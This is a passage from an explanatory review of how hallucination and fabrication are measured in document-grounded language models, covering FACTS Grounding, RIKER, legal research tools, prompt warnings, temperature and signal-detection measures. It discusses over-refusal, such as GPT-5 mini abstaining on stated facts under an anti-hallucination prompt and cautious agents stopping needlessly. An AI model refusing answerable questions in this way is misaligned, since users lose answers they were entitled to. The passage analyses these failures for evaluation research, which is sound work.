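*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the same requests but revised the judges' instructions and replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. About half of the requests are private. Google DeepMind (2025) put Kaggle, a Google-owned data science platform, in charge of holding the private sets and testing the models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest support score of the 15 models, at 74.2%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, although it had the best average across the four tests in the FACTS suite. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, its successor GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. These scores are for the models of late 2025, and they can't be used to measure improvement since the first version of the test, where the top score was 83.6%, because the judges had changed.

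Cheng and colleagues give a margin of error of about two points for most of these scores. That is roughly what 1,719 requests would produce by chance, so it doesn't allow for mistakes by the judges, which are common. The researchers compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses, of which people considered 252 supported and 68 unsupported. The published accuracy figures imply these errors:

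| Judge | Supported responses it rejected | Unsupported responses it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 of 252 | 35 of 68 |
| GPT-5 | 69 of 252 | 22 of 68 |

The two judges' average support score for these responses would be about 70%, even before the check for evasive answers, whereas people judged 79% of them to be supported. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that a careful reader would find unsupported claims in 30% of a model's responses. The ranking may be more reliable than the scores, but both judges are also on the leaderboard, so their bias toward their own writing could affect the ranking.

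### How the two scores can disagree

Suppose a user asks for Ruth Calder's monthly rent. Her lease gives it as $2,400, and no document discusses rents in the area. The table shows how three replies would do on each score, assuming that the tester measures grounding accuracy using the rent taken from the reply.

| Reply | Grounding accuracy | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| "$2,400 a month, which is low for the area." | Correct | Fails, because no document supports the comparison |
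| "Calder's lease sets a monthly rent." | Wrong | Supported, but should fail the check for evasive answers |
| "$2,400 a month, according to her agent's staff review." | Correct | Depends on whether the judge checks the citation |

The first reply may even be true, if the model's training data covered local rents. The third gives the right figure but cites the staff review, which doesn't contain it. A judge could pass the third reply because the lease supports the figure, or fail it because the cited document doesn't.

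*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI tools for legal research, separated these problems. It counted a response as correct if it was factually accurate and relevant to the question. A correct response was grounded if it cited legal sources that supported its main claims, misgrounded if the sources it cited didn't support them, and ungrounded if it cited none for them.

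For example, a tool could correctly state that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The response would be grounded if it cited *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the ruling that established the right, but misgrounded if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. Magesh and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if it was either incorrect or misgrounded.

The sources also had to be legally applicable. If a tool retrieves a ruling from the wrong jurisdiction and describes it accurately, the response would get a passing support score because it matches the supplied text. Magesh and colleagues would still call it misgrounded because the ruling doesn't settle the question.

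One study tested three commercial tools that search legal databases before answering, using 202 questions. People graded every response, and a separate grader agreed with the original label on 85% of a sample.

| Outcome | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (correct and grounded) | 65% | 42% | About 20% |
| Incomplete (refused or ungrounded) | 18% | 25% | 62% |
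| Hallucinated (incorrect or misgrounded) | 17% | 33% | About 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. Excluding incomplete responses, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's responses and nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's were hallucinated.

Poor search results contributed to 47% of the hallucinated responses from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. A support score could catch many of the reasoning errors by comparing the response with the retrieved text. It would be less useful when the search returned the wrong text and the tool described it faithfully.

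In one example from the paper, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI what is effectively a probe question, requesting notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool cited a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, but another judge had written the opinion. The case probably came up because the plaintiff's name was William Luther. LexisNexis advertised hallucination-free citations, and this one fit that claim only in the sense that the case existed.

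These percentages are not a guide to the current products, because Magesh and colleagues ran the tests between March and May 2024 and LexisNexis has since released a new version of its tool. *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in the online legal journal LLRX, advises caution for the same reason. Magesh and colleagues also chose difficult questions to test the companies' claims, so the rates may not match those in everyday legal work.

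### What grounding accuracy misses

Because grounding accuracy excludes probe questions, it can't show whether a model would invent a rent for Owen Pratt. The possible exception is an L03 question about a clause that the lease lacks. In Roig's first study, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Coder-480B had similar grounding accuracy at 128,000 tokens (89.4% and 87.6%), but their fabrication rates were 40.0% and 15.8%.

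Wrong answers and abstentions lower grounding accuracy equally, so two models can both score 90% on 100 questions when one abstains on ten and the other answers ten incorrectly. The user has to look up the answers the first model didn't give, but may not notice the second model's errors.

Another FACTS test shows how large this difference can be. Models answer factual questions without being given documents, and Cheng and colleagues report how often each model declines to answer. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each answered about 16% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 67.6%, leaving about 16% wrong, while Grok 4 Fast declined 14.4%, leaving about 70% wrong.

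Another researcher could produce the same breakdown for RIKER by sorting the errors on answerable questions into wrong answers and abstentions, because Roig released the models' raw replies from the second study.

### What support scores miss

FACTS Grounding has no probe questions either, because the writers had to make requests that the document could satisfy. When a model abstains, it is therefore nearly always over-refusing.

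Adding probe questions would not be enough to make the benchmark a good test of fabrication. In the original version, the judges checking for evasive answers were given the request, the response and another response for comparison, but not the document. The researchers had tried including the document and found that the judges did worse. If a user asked for Pratt's rent and the model correctly replied that the documents don't give it, a judge could not directly check whether that was true.

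A support score can also reward a model for copying safe passages. Suppose Calder's lease lists four things she must do before moving out, and a user asks what they are. If the model copies only the first, everything it writes is supported. Because the reply looks like an answer, judges who can't see the lease may not realize that three duties are missing.

Cheng and colleagues use a stricter method for questions about images. People first list the essential facts, and a response must cover them without contradicting the image, the list or common knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of responses and avoided contradictions in 58.8%, but did both in 46.9%. A tester could write similar lists for documents, but that would require much of the work that a support score is meant to avoid.

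Short answers also have an advantage, as on Vectara's leaderboard. Magesh and colleagues noticed the same effect in their hallucination rates. Westlaw's tool hallucinated most and wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. But length wasn't the only cause of its errors.

### The five scores compared

In this table, a refusal is any abstention, whether or not the documents contain the answer.

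| Score | Questions | What the grader checks | Denominator | What a refusal earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate | Probe questions | Whether the reply gives a specific answer | All replies to probe questions | Full credit: it lowers the rate |
| Claim-based faithfulness | Any, but usually ones the documents can answer | Whether the documents support each statement | Statements in the reply | Often a blank, sometimes 0 or 1 |
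| Combined faithfulness | Single-document answerable questions and probe questions | Whether the final answer matches the ground truth | All replies to both kinds of question | Credit on probe questions, none on answerable ones |
| Grounding accuracy | Single-document answerable questions | Whether the final answer matches the ground truth | All replies to these questions | No credit, the same as a wrong answer |
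| Support score (FACTS Grounding) | Requests the document can satisfy | Whether the document supports the whole response, and whether it addresses the request | All responses | No credit if the judges rule that it doesn't address the request |

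## What changes the rate: document length, instructions and sampling

A model's fabrication rate can change with the length of the documents it is given, the wording of the prompt and the sampling settings. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from Z.ai, invented answers to about 7% of probe questions when it had 32,000 tokens of documents and about 70% when it had 200,000.

The most detailed evidence on length comes from Roig's second study. He tested 35 open-weight models with 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens of documents, at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and ran every combination eight times. The tests used 172 billion tokens, more than 99% of them input.

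### Longer documents

The lowest fabrication rate was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens, 3.19% at 128,000 and 10.25% at 200,000. These rates come from two models, so the full increase doesn't measure how much one model got worse. GLM-4.5 had the lowest rate at the two shorter lengths, but Roig didn't test it at 200,000 tokens because it doesn't support that much text. Qwen3-Next had the lowest rate at 200,000 tokens, and its rate was already 7.99% at 128,000. Because of the models' length limits, only 26 of the 35 took the 128,000-token test and only 11 took the 200,000-token test.

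Comparing the same models across lengths is fairer. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose for 19 of the 26 models and fell for 7, with a median increase of about 2.7 percentage points across all 26. The table shows the lowest rate at each length for each of the 11 models that took all three tests.

| | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
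| GLM-4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Average of all 11 models | 23.6% | 26.6% | 39.1% |
| Average without the two GLM models | 26.3% | 29.8% | 34.8% |

Qwen3-Next and GLM-4.6 tied at the shortest length, so testing them only there would have given a company no reason to prefer either. GLM-4.7 improved at 128,000 tokens, but its fabrication rate then more than quadrupled at a longer length. A good result at one length is therefore weak evidence about a longer one, even when the model officially supports both.

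GLM-4.6's sharp rise in fabrication is unlikely to be specific to one set of documents. In Roig's first study, which used a different collection, its fabrication rate rose from 10.2% to 22.9% and then 78.6%. Its accuracy over all question types also fell in the second study, from 93.26% at 32,000 tokens to 37.65% at 200,000, the longest length. Roig doesn't identify the cause.

The paper's text sometimes gives a different impression from its tables. The text gives 17 as the number of models with a rate above 25% at 32,000 tokens, but the table of lowest rates has 20. The text also attributes much of the loss in overall accuracy at 128,000 tokens to fabrication, citing Llama 3.3 70B, whose overall accuracy fell by 28.3 points while its fabrication rate rose by 12.2 points. If a third of the questions were probes, as the published scores suggest, the extra fabrications explain only about 4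 of the 28 points, and most of the loss came from questions that the documents did answer.

Some of the models whose fabrication rates fell may not have become more careful. Llama 3.2 1B's rate dropped from 47.49% to 28.33%, but this very small model answered fewer than one in six single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens. It may have abstained more often on all questions, including those it could have answered from the text. Only an over-refusal rate at each length would show whether it did.

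### Newer models at the same lengths

Several newer models have had fabrication rates well below 10% at 200,000 tokens. Roig had concluded that no model could stay below 10% at that length, which was true of the 11 he tested. In June 2026, Lewis published RIKER results for 54 set-ups at 200,000 tokens, counting a model more than once if it ran with different settings. Eighteen of them had fabrication rates below 10%. The largest Qwen3.5 model had a rate of 0.3% with reasoning switched on. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.4, on its medium reasoning setting, went from 1.6% at 32,000 tokens to 0.4% at 128,000 and 0.7% at 200,000.

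Between the shortest and longest documents, the fabrication rate still rose in 46 of the 54 set-ups, fell in 7 and stayed the same in one. The median rise was between four and five percentage points. Lewis' company supplied hardware for Roig's study and worked with Roig's employer on the new results, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

Lewis describes fabrication as less sensitive to document length than reading is, while Roig calls length the strongest driver of fabrication. These claims are compatible because length raises the fabrication rate for most models but harms other skills more, especially combining facts from many documents.

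### More text also means more lookalikes

RIKER makes a test longer by adding documents, so other things change along with the number of tokens. In Roig's first study, the shortest collection had 110 documents (10 of them leases), the middle one had 369 (37 leases), and the longest had 637 (60 leases).

More leases mean more names and figures that a model could confuse. A collection of 60 leases is more likely than one of 10 to include an Owen Platt, and it has more pet deposits that a model could wrongly attribute to Ruth Calder. A rise in the fabrication rate could come from the length of the text, from these similar names and figures, or from both.

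The questions change along with the documents, and if the new questions happened to be harder, most of the 26 models' rates would have risen together. If each rate were equally likely to rise or fall, 19 or more rises would happen by chance only about one time in 70, but that calculation assumes the rates move independently, and all the models faced the same new documents and questions.

A tester could separate these explanations by adding text that contains no tenants, such as a building manual, to the same ten leases. If the rate rose, length would be the likely cause. The tester could then replace the manual with more leases, keeping the total length the same, to measure the effect of lookalikes.

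Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, came closer to this design. They condensed *La Comédie humaine*, Honoré de Balzac's series of novels and stories, from about two million tokens to the lengths they needed. They then inserted a paragraph of invented facts about the characters and asked 30 questions. Some asked for a stated fact, others required an inference, and the rest were probes about things the story doesn't mention. The paper uses "faithfulness" in yet another sense, to mean the share of probes that the model handled correctly, so the fabrication rate is 100% minus that score.

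They tested four commercial models from late 2025, at ten lengths up to each model's maximum. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fabrication rate was 14.0% at its maximum of a million tokens, compared with an average of 13.5% over all ten lengths. GPT-5 mini's rate was 27.0% at 272,000 tokens, about one point above its average. The gap was larger for DeepSeek-V3.2 (16.0% at maximum length, 13.3% on average) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (22.0% and 16.8%), but none of the four deteriorated as severely as GLM-4.6.

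These results suggest that extra text alone doesn't necessarily raise the fabrication rate much. They don't fully isolate the effect of length, because a condensed story probably has fewer characters and events as well as fewer words. A novel also contains nothing comparable to 60 leases that all follow the same pattern.

### Telling a model not to make things up

Companies often try to prevent fabrication by adding a warning to the prompt. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili ran every test with and without one. Their standard prompt told the model to find the answer in the story or, if it wasn't stated there, to give the most logical answer that followed directly from the text. The prompt didn't mention abstaining, so some fabricated answers may have been attempts to follow the instructions.

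The stricter prompt added one rule, which told the model to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the story neither stated nor implied the information. The rule also prohibited "any assumption, inference beyond the text, or hallucination" and ended with "Don't make it up."

The table gives averages over all the lengths and positions tested.

| Model | Fabrication rate, standard prompt | Fabrication rate, with the warning | Stated facts found, standard prompt | Stated facts found, with the warning |
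|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 25.9% | 10.2% | 96.4% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.3% | 8.8% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5% | 13.0% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.8% | 17.6% | 78.7% | 78.8% |

The warning clearly helped GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. It made almost no difference to the other two, although the paper's appendix describes an improvement across all the models.

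With the warning, GPT-5 mini also became worse at finding stated facts and making inferences, and the loss was larger with longer text. At its maximum length, the warning cut its fabrication rate from 27% to 10%, but the share of stated facts it found fell from 89% to 72%, and its score on inferences fell from 88% to 68%. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this loss a "safety tax" and attribute it to over-refusal.

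Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how often people ask about things that are missing. Suppose 5 of every 100 questions are probes and the other 95 ask for stated facts. At GPT-5 mini's maximum length, the warning would prevent about one invented answer and lose about 16 correct ones. A company might still accept that if an invented answer could lead to a lawsuit, because a user who gets an abstention at least knows to look elsewhere.

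A second experiment shows that a model can have a low fabrication rate because it has stopped answering. The researchers filled each model's context window with text and scattered ten facts through it in nine different patterns. In the pattern with most of the facts near the middle, GPT-5 mini found 6 of the 10 facts with the standard prompt and invented answers to 2 of 10 probes. With the warning, it invented no answers but also found none of the facts.

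Ebrahimzadeh and Salili argue that models fail when facts are dispersed, which they call "distributional collapse". GPT-5 mini's results don't fit that description well. It found all ten facts when they were spread evenly through the text, but none in one of the patterns that clustered them near the centre, even without the warning. A weakness at finding facts in the middle of long texts would be a simpler explanation for this model. Each result also comes from a single prompt with ten questions of each kind, so one bad response could affect all ten.

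GPT-5 mini graded the replies, including its own. It agreed with a human grader on 59 of 60 replies, so grading errors probably don't explain differences as large as GPT-5 mini's. Roig didn't compare different instructions, so it isn't clear how much a warning like this would change RIKER's rates. Finding that a novel never mentions something may also be easier or harder than noticing a missing clause in a lease.

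The same two experiments provide rare evidence about contexts of a million tokens. RIKER's published results stop at 200,000 tokens, and Roig lists tests of 400,000 or more as future work. At a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a fabrication rate of 14% with either prompt in the first experiment. In the second, it invented answers to 5 of 90 probes with the standard prompt and 1 of 90 with the warning. Its rate at that length remains uncertain because the experiments used so few questions and their results differed so much.

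### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. Lewis tested 16 models with and without reasoning on 32,000 tokens of documents. Reasoning lowered the fabrication rate for 12 and raised it for 4. The table includes the largest changes in each direction.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
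| Nemotron 3 Super | 69.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 15.9% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 14.4% | 28.4% |

Changing the reasoning setting alone can take Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model, from a nearly unusable result to an excellent one, so a fabrication rate for such a model is not very informative unless the setting is reported with it. More reasoning doesn't always lower the rate, though. GPT-5.4 mini invented answers to 18.5% of probes on its medium setting and 20.9% on its high one.

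In *AbstentionBench*, by contrast, reasoning training made models abstain less often overall. But Lewis switched reasoning on and off within the same model, while *AbstentionBench* measured the effect of extra training. RIKER also supplies documents that a model can check for the missing tenant or clause, whereas many *AbstentionBench* questions give it nothing to check. Reasoning may help when the model has something to check and hurt otherwise, but neither study tested this directly.

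### Temperature

Roig argues that setting the temperature to zero can increase fabrication, although people often do so for factual answers because they expect less randomness to mean fewer mistakes. He compared the four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. The fabrication rate was lowest at zero in 42 combinations and at one of the three higher temperatures in the other 48.

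The comparison covers temperature zero and three higher temperatures. If temperature had no effect, each of the four would have the lowest fabrication rate in about a quarter of the 90 combinations, or 22 to 23. Zero had the lowest rate in 42, while the higher temperatures averaged 16 each. On these figures, a user who had to choose one temperature to minimize fabrication would do better with zero than with a higher setting picked at random.

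The figures aren't strong evidence for temperature zero either. Many of the 90 combinations involve the same model on different hardware or at another length, so they aren't independent. Roig doesn't explain how he counted ties. A model's eight replies to a question also tend to be more alike at zero, so averaging them removes less of the random variation, which makes zero more likely to score either best or worst by chance.

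Temperature usually has a small effect. On AMD hardware with 128,000 tokens of documents, DeepSeek-V3.1's fabrication rate was 7.71% at temperature zero and 9.79% at 1.0. At 32,000 tokens, Roig's tables give each model's rate at the temperature with the best overall accuracy, as well as its lowest rate at any temperature. The two never differ by more than 3.6 points, and part of that gap is due to chance, because the lowest rate is picked from several results. The gaps between models, or between reasoning and no reasoning, can be more than ten times as large.

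### Replies that never finish

Temperature has a clearer effect on how often a model reaches the length limit before finishing its reply, which Roig calls coherence loss. The table gives the share of all replies, not just replies to probe questions, that the testing software cut off.

| Model and length of documents | Temperature 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
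| Qwen3-Next, 200,000 tokens | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM-4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM-4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

In eight of the ten cases Roig lists, the number of cut-off replies falls steadily as the temperature rises. In the other two, it is also far lower at 1.0 than at zero. With 32,000 tokens of documents, most models had few or no cut-off replies at any temperature.

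Roig's explanation is that a model at temperature zero always selects the most likely next token. Once it has repeated a phrase a few times, the most likely continuation may be the same phrase again, so it keeps repeating it. At a higher temperature, the model sometimes selects a different token, which can break the loop.

At a temperature of zero and with 128,000 tokens of documents, 0.29% of GLM-4.7's replies never finished. Even a rate this low can matter in a large company. If 1,000 employees each asked ten questions a day, about 29 replies a day would never finish. Roig found no such failures for this model and length at a temperature of 1.0.

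*Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of how models respond to impossible programming requests, found that replies that ran out of space contained long, coherent deliberation rather than repetitive loops. One model, MiniMax-M3, retried the 28 requests it had failed to finish, this time with a limit of 131,072 tokens. It completed 23 but used up the new limit on the other five without producing an answer. Some of the cut-off replies in Roig's tests, especially from models that reason at length, may also have needed more space.

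In Roig's first study, loops mostly affected questions that required combining many documents. Loops can't explain GLM-4.6's fabrication rate of about 70% in the second study, because fewer than 5% of its replies at that length were cut off at any temperature.

Reducing loops doesn't necessarily make the answers more accurate. In the first study, Roig raised GLM-4.6's temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 with 200,000 tokens of documents. The number of cut-off replies fell from 184 to 4, out of about 4,200, but overall accuracy also fell, from 37% to 27%.

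## Whether reading well predicts refusing well

In both RIKER papers, Roig argues that finding facts in documents and declining to invent them are distinct capabilities. The clearest example comes from the larger study, in tests with 32,000 tokens of documents. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B read about equally well, with grounding accuracies of 91.47% and 90.18%, but their fabrication rates were 3.37% and 49.50%. Either model would probably get Ruth Calder's rent right, but Llama would also invent a rent for Owen Pratt about half the time.

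Those are each model's best scores, and the two scores can come from different settings. At the single setting where each model had its best overall accuracy, the contrast is just as large, with fabrication rates of 5.75% and 53.04%. Roig's first study used other documents and found rates of 6.8% and 39.8% for the same two models, although GLM 4.5 Air also read somewhat better in that test. The difference is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but one extreme pair of models can't show how closely the two abilities are correlated in general.

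### Reading and fabrication across 35 models

The larger study's results at 32,000 tokens point to a stronger link between the two abilities than the description in its conclusion, "weakly correlated". The scores of all 35 models give a correlation of about −0.69 between grounding accuracy and the fabrication rate, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means that one score always falls in step as the other rises. Differences in reading therefore account for just under half of the variation in fabrication.

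The link holds without the weakest models. Leaving out the seven with grounding accuracy below 70% gives a correlation of about −0.67. The same calculation for the 24 models in the first study's 128,000-token test gives about −0.57.

Among the 12 models with a grounding accuracy of at least 94%, the correlation between grounding accuracy and fabrication rate is weaker, at about −0.34. That estimate is very uncertain (95% interval roughly −0.77 to +0.29), and correlations tend to shrink when one of the scores barely varies. Even so, models with similar grounding accuracy can fabricate at very different rates. MiniMax M2 and Llama 4 Maverick had grounding accuracies of 96.63% and 96.73%, but MiniMax M2 invented answers to 6.65% of probe questions and Maverick to 28.67%.

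| Grounding accuracy | Models | Lowest fabrication rate | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% or more | 12 | 1.9% | 12.3% | 28.7% |
| 80% to 94% | 16 | 5.8% | 26.7% | 57.4% |
| Below 70% | 7 | 40.0% | 46.2% | 79.5% |

In these results, reading well looks necessary but not sufficient for a low fabrication rate. No model that read poorly had a low rate, and rates among models that read well ranged from very low to high.

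The design of the probe questions helps explain this. Noticing that a lease has no pet clause is partly a reading task. The model then has to abstain instead of offering a plausible figure, and questions with answers in the documents don't test that step. Some of the correlation may also come from the scoring, because a model that ignores the required answer format or often fails to finish its replies could lose marks on both kinds of question.

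Roig is right that grounding accuracy can't substitute for a fabrication rate. But the two are substantially correlated, and a model that reads badly will probably also fabricate a lot.

### Why the "Gap" is misleading

To find models that fabricate more than their reading would predict, Roig uses a measure called the Gap:

Gap = grounding accuracy + fabrication rate − 100

The reasoning is that a model with 90% grounding accuracy should fabricate about 10% of the time, which would make its Gap zero. Roig calls models with a Gap below +5 "well-calibrated" and those above +15 "fabrication-prone". Llama 3.1 70B has a Gap of +39.7.

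There is no reason to expect the two error rates to match. One is the share of answerable questions that a model gets wrong, the other is the share of probe questions that it answers, and a tester could change either by writing harder questions. A straight line fitted to the 35 models puts the typical fabrication rate at about 24% when grounding accuracy is 90%, rather than the 10% that matching error rates would give. GLM 4.5 Air's fabrication rate is about 18 points below that line, and Llama 3.1 70B's is about 29 points above it. Llama, Roig's example, is further from the line than any other model, so it is an outlier, but a less extreme one than its Gap suggests.

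The Gap also improves when a model reads worse. Llama 3.2 3B answered only 50.79% of single-document questions correctly and fabricated answers to 42.29% of probes. Its Gap is therefore about −7, in the same "well-calibrated" group as GLM 4.5. A model that refused every question would have a Gap of −100, the best possible.

### Separating discernment from readiness to answer

One model may fabricate more often than another because it is worse at detecting that an answer is missing, or because it detects this equally well but is more likely to answer anyway. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint sounds and lights, provides a way to measure these two factors separately.

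The theory assumes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence that the answer is missing. Probe questions give more of it on average than answerable questions, but the amounts overlap because the two kinds can look alike. The model abstains when the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime") and measures how well the model tells the two kinds of question apart. The threshold's position is called the criterion, or *c*.

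Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, used these formulas:

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A hit is an abstention when the model should abstain, and a false alarm is an abstention when it should answer. For questions about documents, the hit rate is 100% minus the fabrication rate, and the false-alarm rate is the over-refusal rate. The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A positive *c* means the model is biased towards answering.

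Suppose one model abstains on 84% of probe questions and 16% of answerable ones. Its *d′* is 1 − (−1) = 2, and its *c* is 0. Another model abstains on 50% of probe questions and 2.3% of answerable ones. Its *d′* is 0 − (−2) = 2, and its *c* is 1. The two models are equally good at distinguishing probe questions from answerable ones, but the second has a fabrication rate about three times as high (50% against 16%) because its threshold for abstaining is higher.

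A change in instructions can have the same effect. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's warning not to make things up made GPT-5 mini fabricate less but also find fewer stated facts. If the model abstained whenever it missed a fact at its maximum length, its *d′* was about 1.8 without the warning and 1.9 with it, while its *c* fell from 0.3 to −0.3. On that assumption, the warning made the model more cautious but not noticeably better at recognizing missing answers. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals of dangerous requests.

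### What RIKER's scores leave out

*d′* can't be calculated from RIKER's published scores because they don't include an over-refusal rate. Grounding accuracy only sets an upper limit on that rate, which is 8.93% for GLM 4.5 Air and 10.05% for Llama 3.1 70B at their best overall settings. The table combines the models' real fabrication rates at those settings with invented over-refusal rates below the limits.

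| Invented over-refusal rates | GLM 4.5 Air | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 8% for GLM, 0.1% for Llama | *d′* = 3.0, *c* = −0.1 | *d′* = 3.0, *c* = 1.6 |
| 5% for both | *d′* = 3.2, *c* = 0.0 | *d′* = 1.6, *c* = 0.9 |

In the first case, the models are equally good at detecting a missing answer, and Llama just guesses far more readily. In the second, GLM is also much better at detecting one. The first case may be less likely because it requires Llama to refuse almost no answerable questions, but the published scores are consistent with both. Counting the abstentions in the models' raw replies would show which case is correct.

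The formulas assume that the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of question. It would also be safer to calculate *d′* separately for absent names and absent clauses. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes z infinite, as with GLM-4.5's zero fabrications in the first study. The usual correction, which *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* applies, adds half a case to the count and one to the total, so GLM-4.5's 88 abstentions out of 88 would become 88.5 out of 89, or 99.4%.

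### The same measures applied to agents

*AgentAbstain* tested 17 models as agents that could use tools to do things such as send emails or cancel bookings. The test uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, and in each pair the agent should complete one task and stop on the other. In one task, the agent has to prepare a briefing from an approved 2024 document, but the file is labelled 2024 and the official register lists 2025.

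Values of *d′* ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. The models therefore differed in how well they recognized when to stop, not only in how eager they were to act. The criterion varied as well:

| Model | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 0.85 |
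| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.54 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were about equally good at telling when to stop. The formulas give Opus a stopping rate of about 80% on tasks where it should stop and 19% on tasks where it shouldn't, compared with about 66% and 9% for GPT-5.5. *d′* hardly changed from one DeepSeek version to the next, but the newer model was more likely to act. Judged by fabrication rate alone, it would seem to have become worse at telling when to stop.

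The paper also concludes that knowing when to stop is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. This gives Roig's claim less support than it seems to, because the measure of task-solving counts whether an agent went ahead with the required actions, not whether it did the whole job well. An overly cautious agent scores lower on this measure when it stops, so the measure partly reflects over-refusal. Grounding accuracy, by contrast, requires a correct answer.

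### Looking for separate signals inside models

If reading and refusing are distinct, a model's internal activity might carry separate signals for them. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, looked for these signals in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered up to 300 questions from memory, half of which had no definite answer. Wagner sorted the questions into those the model answered correctly, those it got wrong, and those with no definite answer.

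For each question, he recorded the probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer, a common measure of confidence. He also recorded the model's internal state after it read the question but before it answered. He then trained simple classifiers on each. The table gives their AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random pair of questions, one of each kind, in the right order (guessing would score 0.5).

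| Information used | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Internal state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The model's confidence gave some indication of whether its answer was right, but very little of whether the question was answerable. Its internal state separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones almost perfectly, with the answerable questions it got wrong falling in the same group as those it got right. This grouping held even when Wagner left the wrongly answered questions out of the training, so it did not come from the labels alone.

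However, much of that near-perfect score came from wording. The unanswerable questions were often philosophical, and a classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test with 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. Wording alone scored 0.59 and confidence scored 0.50–0.58, while the same type of classifier scored 0.69–0.73 using the internal state, so a separate signal remained but was much weaker.

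Wagner also told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption in a question instead of answering. The model challenged none of the false assumptions without this instruction and 74% with it, but the instruction also led it to challenge 57% of the sound questions. Qwen2.5 7B did no better than chance, challenging 76% of the false assumptions and 78% of the sound questions.

When a classifier used Llama's internal state to select which questions got the instruction, Llama challenged 42% of false assumptions and 14% of sound questions. By the formulas above, *d′* rose from about 0.5 to 0.9. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the share of challenges that were justified rose from about 56% to 75%, so Wagner overstates the gain by describing it as a rough tripling of precision.

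These results support a distinction between judging an answer and judging a question. They are weaker evidence about how models handle documents, because the models were given none. Recognizing that a question has no definite answer may be a different skill from noticing that a lease has no pet clause.

### The parts that favour answering

Nguyen and colleagues used a setup closer to RIKER's, since two of their three question sets supply a text. They searched ten small models for the components that influence whether a reply begins as an answer or an abstention. They gave every component an adjustable gate that could reduce its effect, tuned the gates to favour answering the answerable questions and abstaining on the others, then applied pressure to open or close all the gates. Components whose gates stayed open despite pressure to close promote answering, and those whose gates stayed closed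 despite pressure to open promote abstention.

These components made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model, with a median of 5.2%. Those that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstention, which were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering that had already built up.

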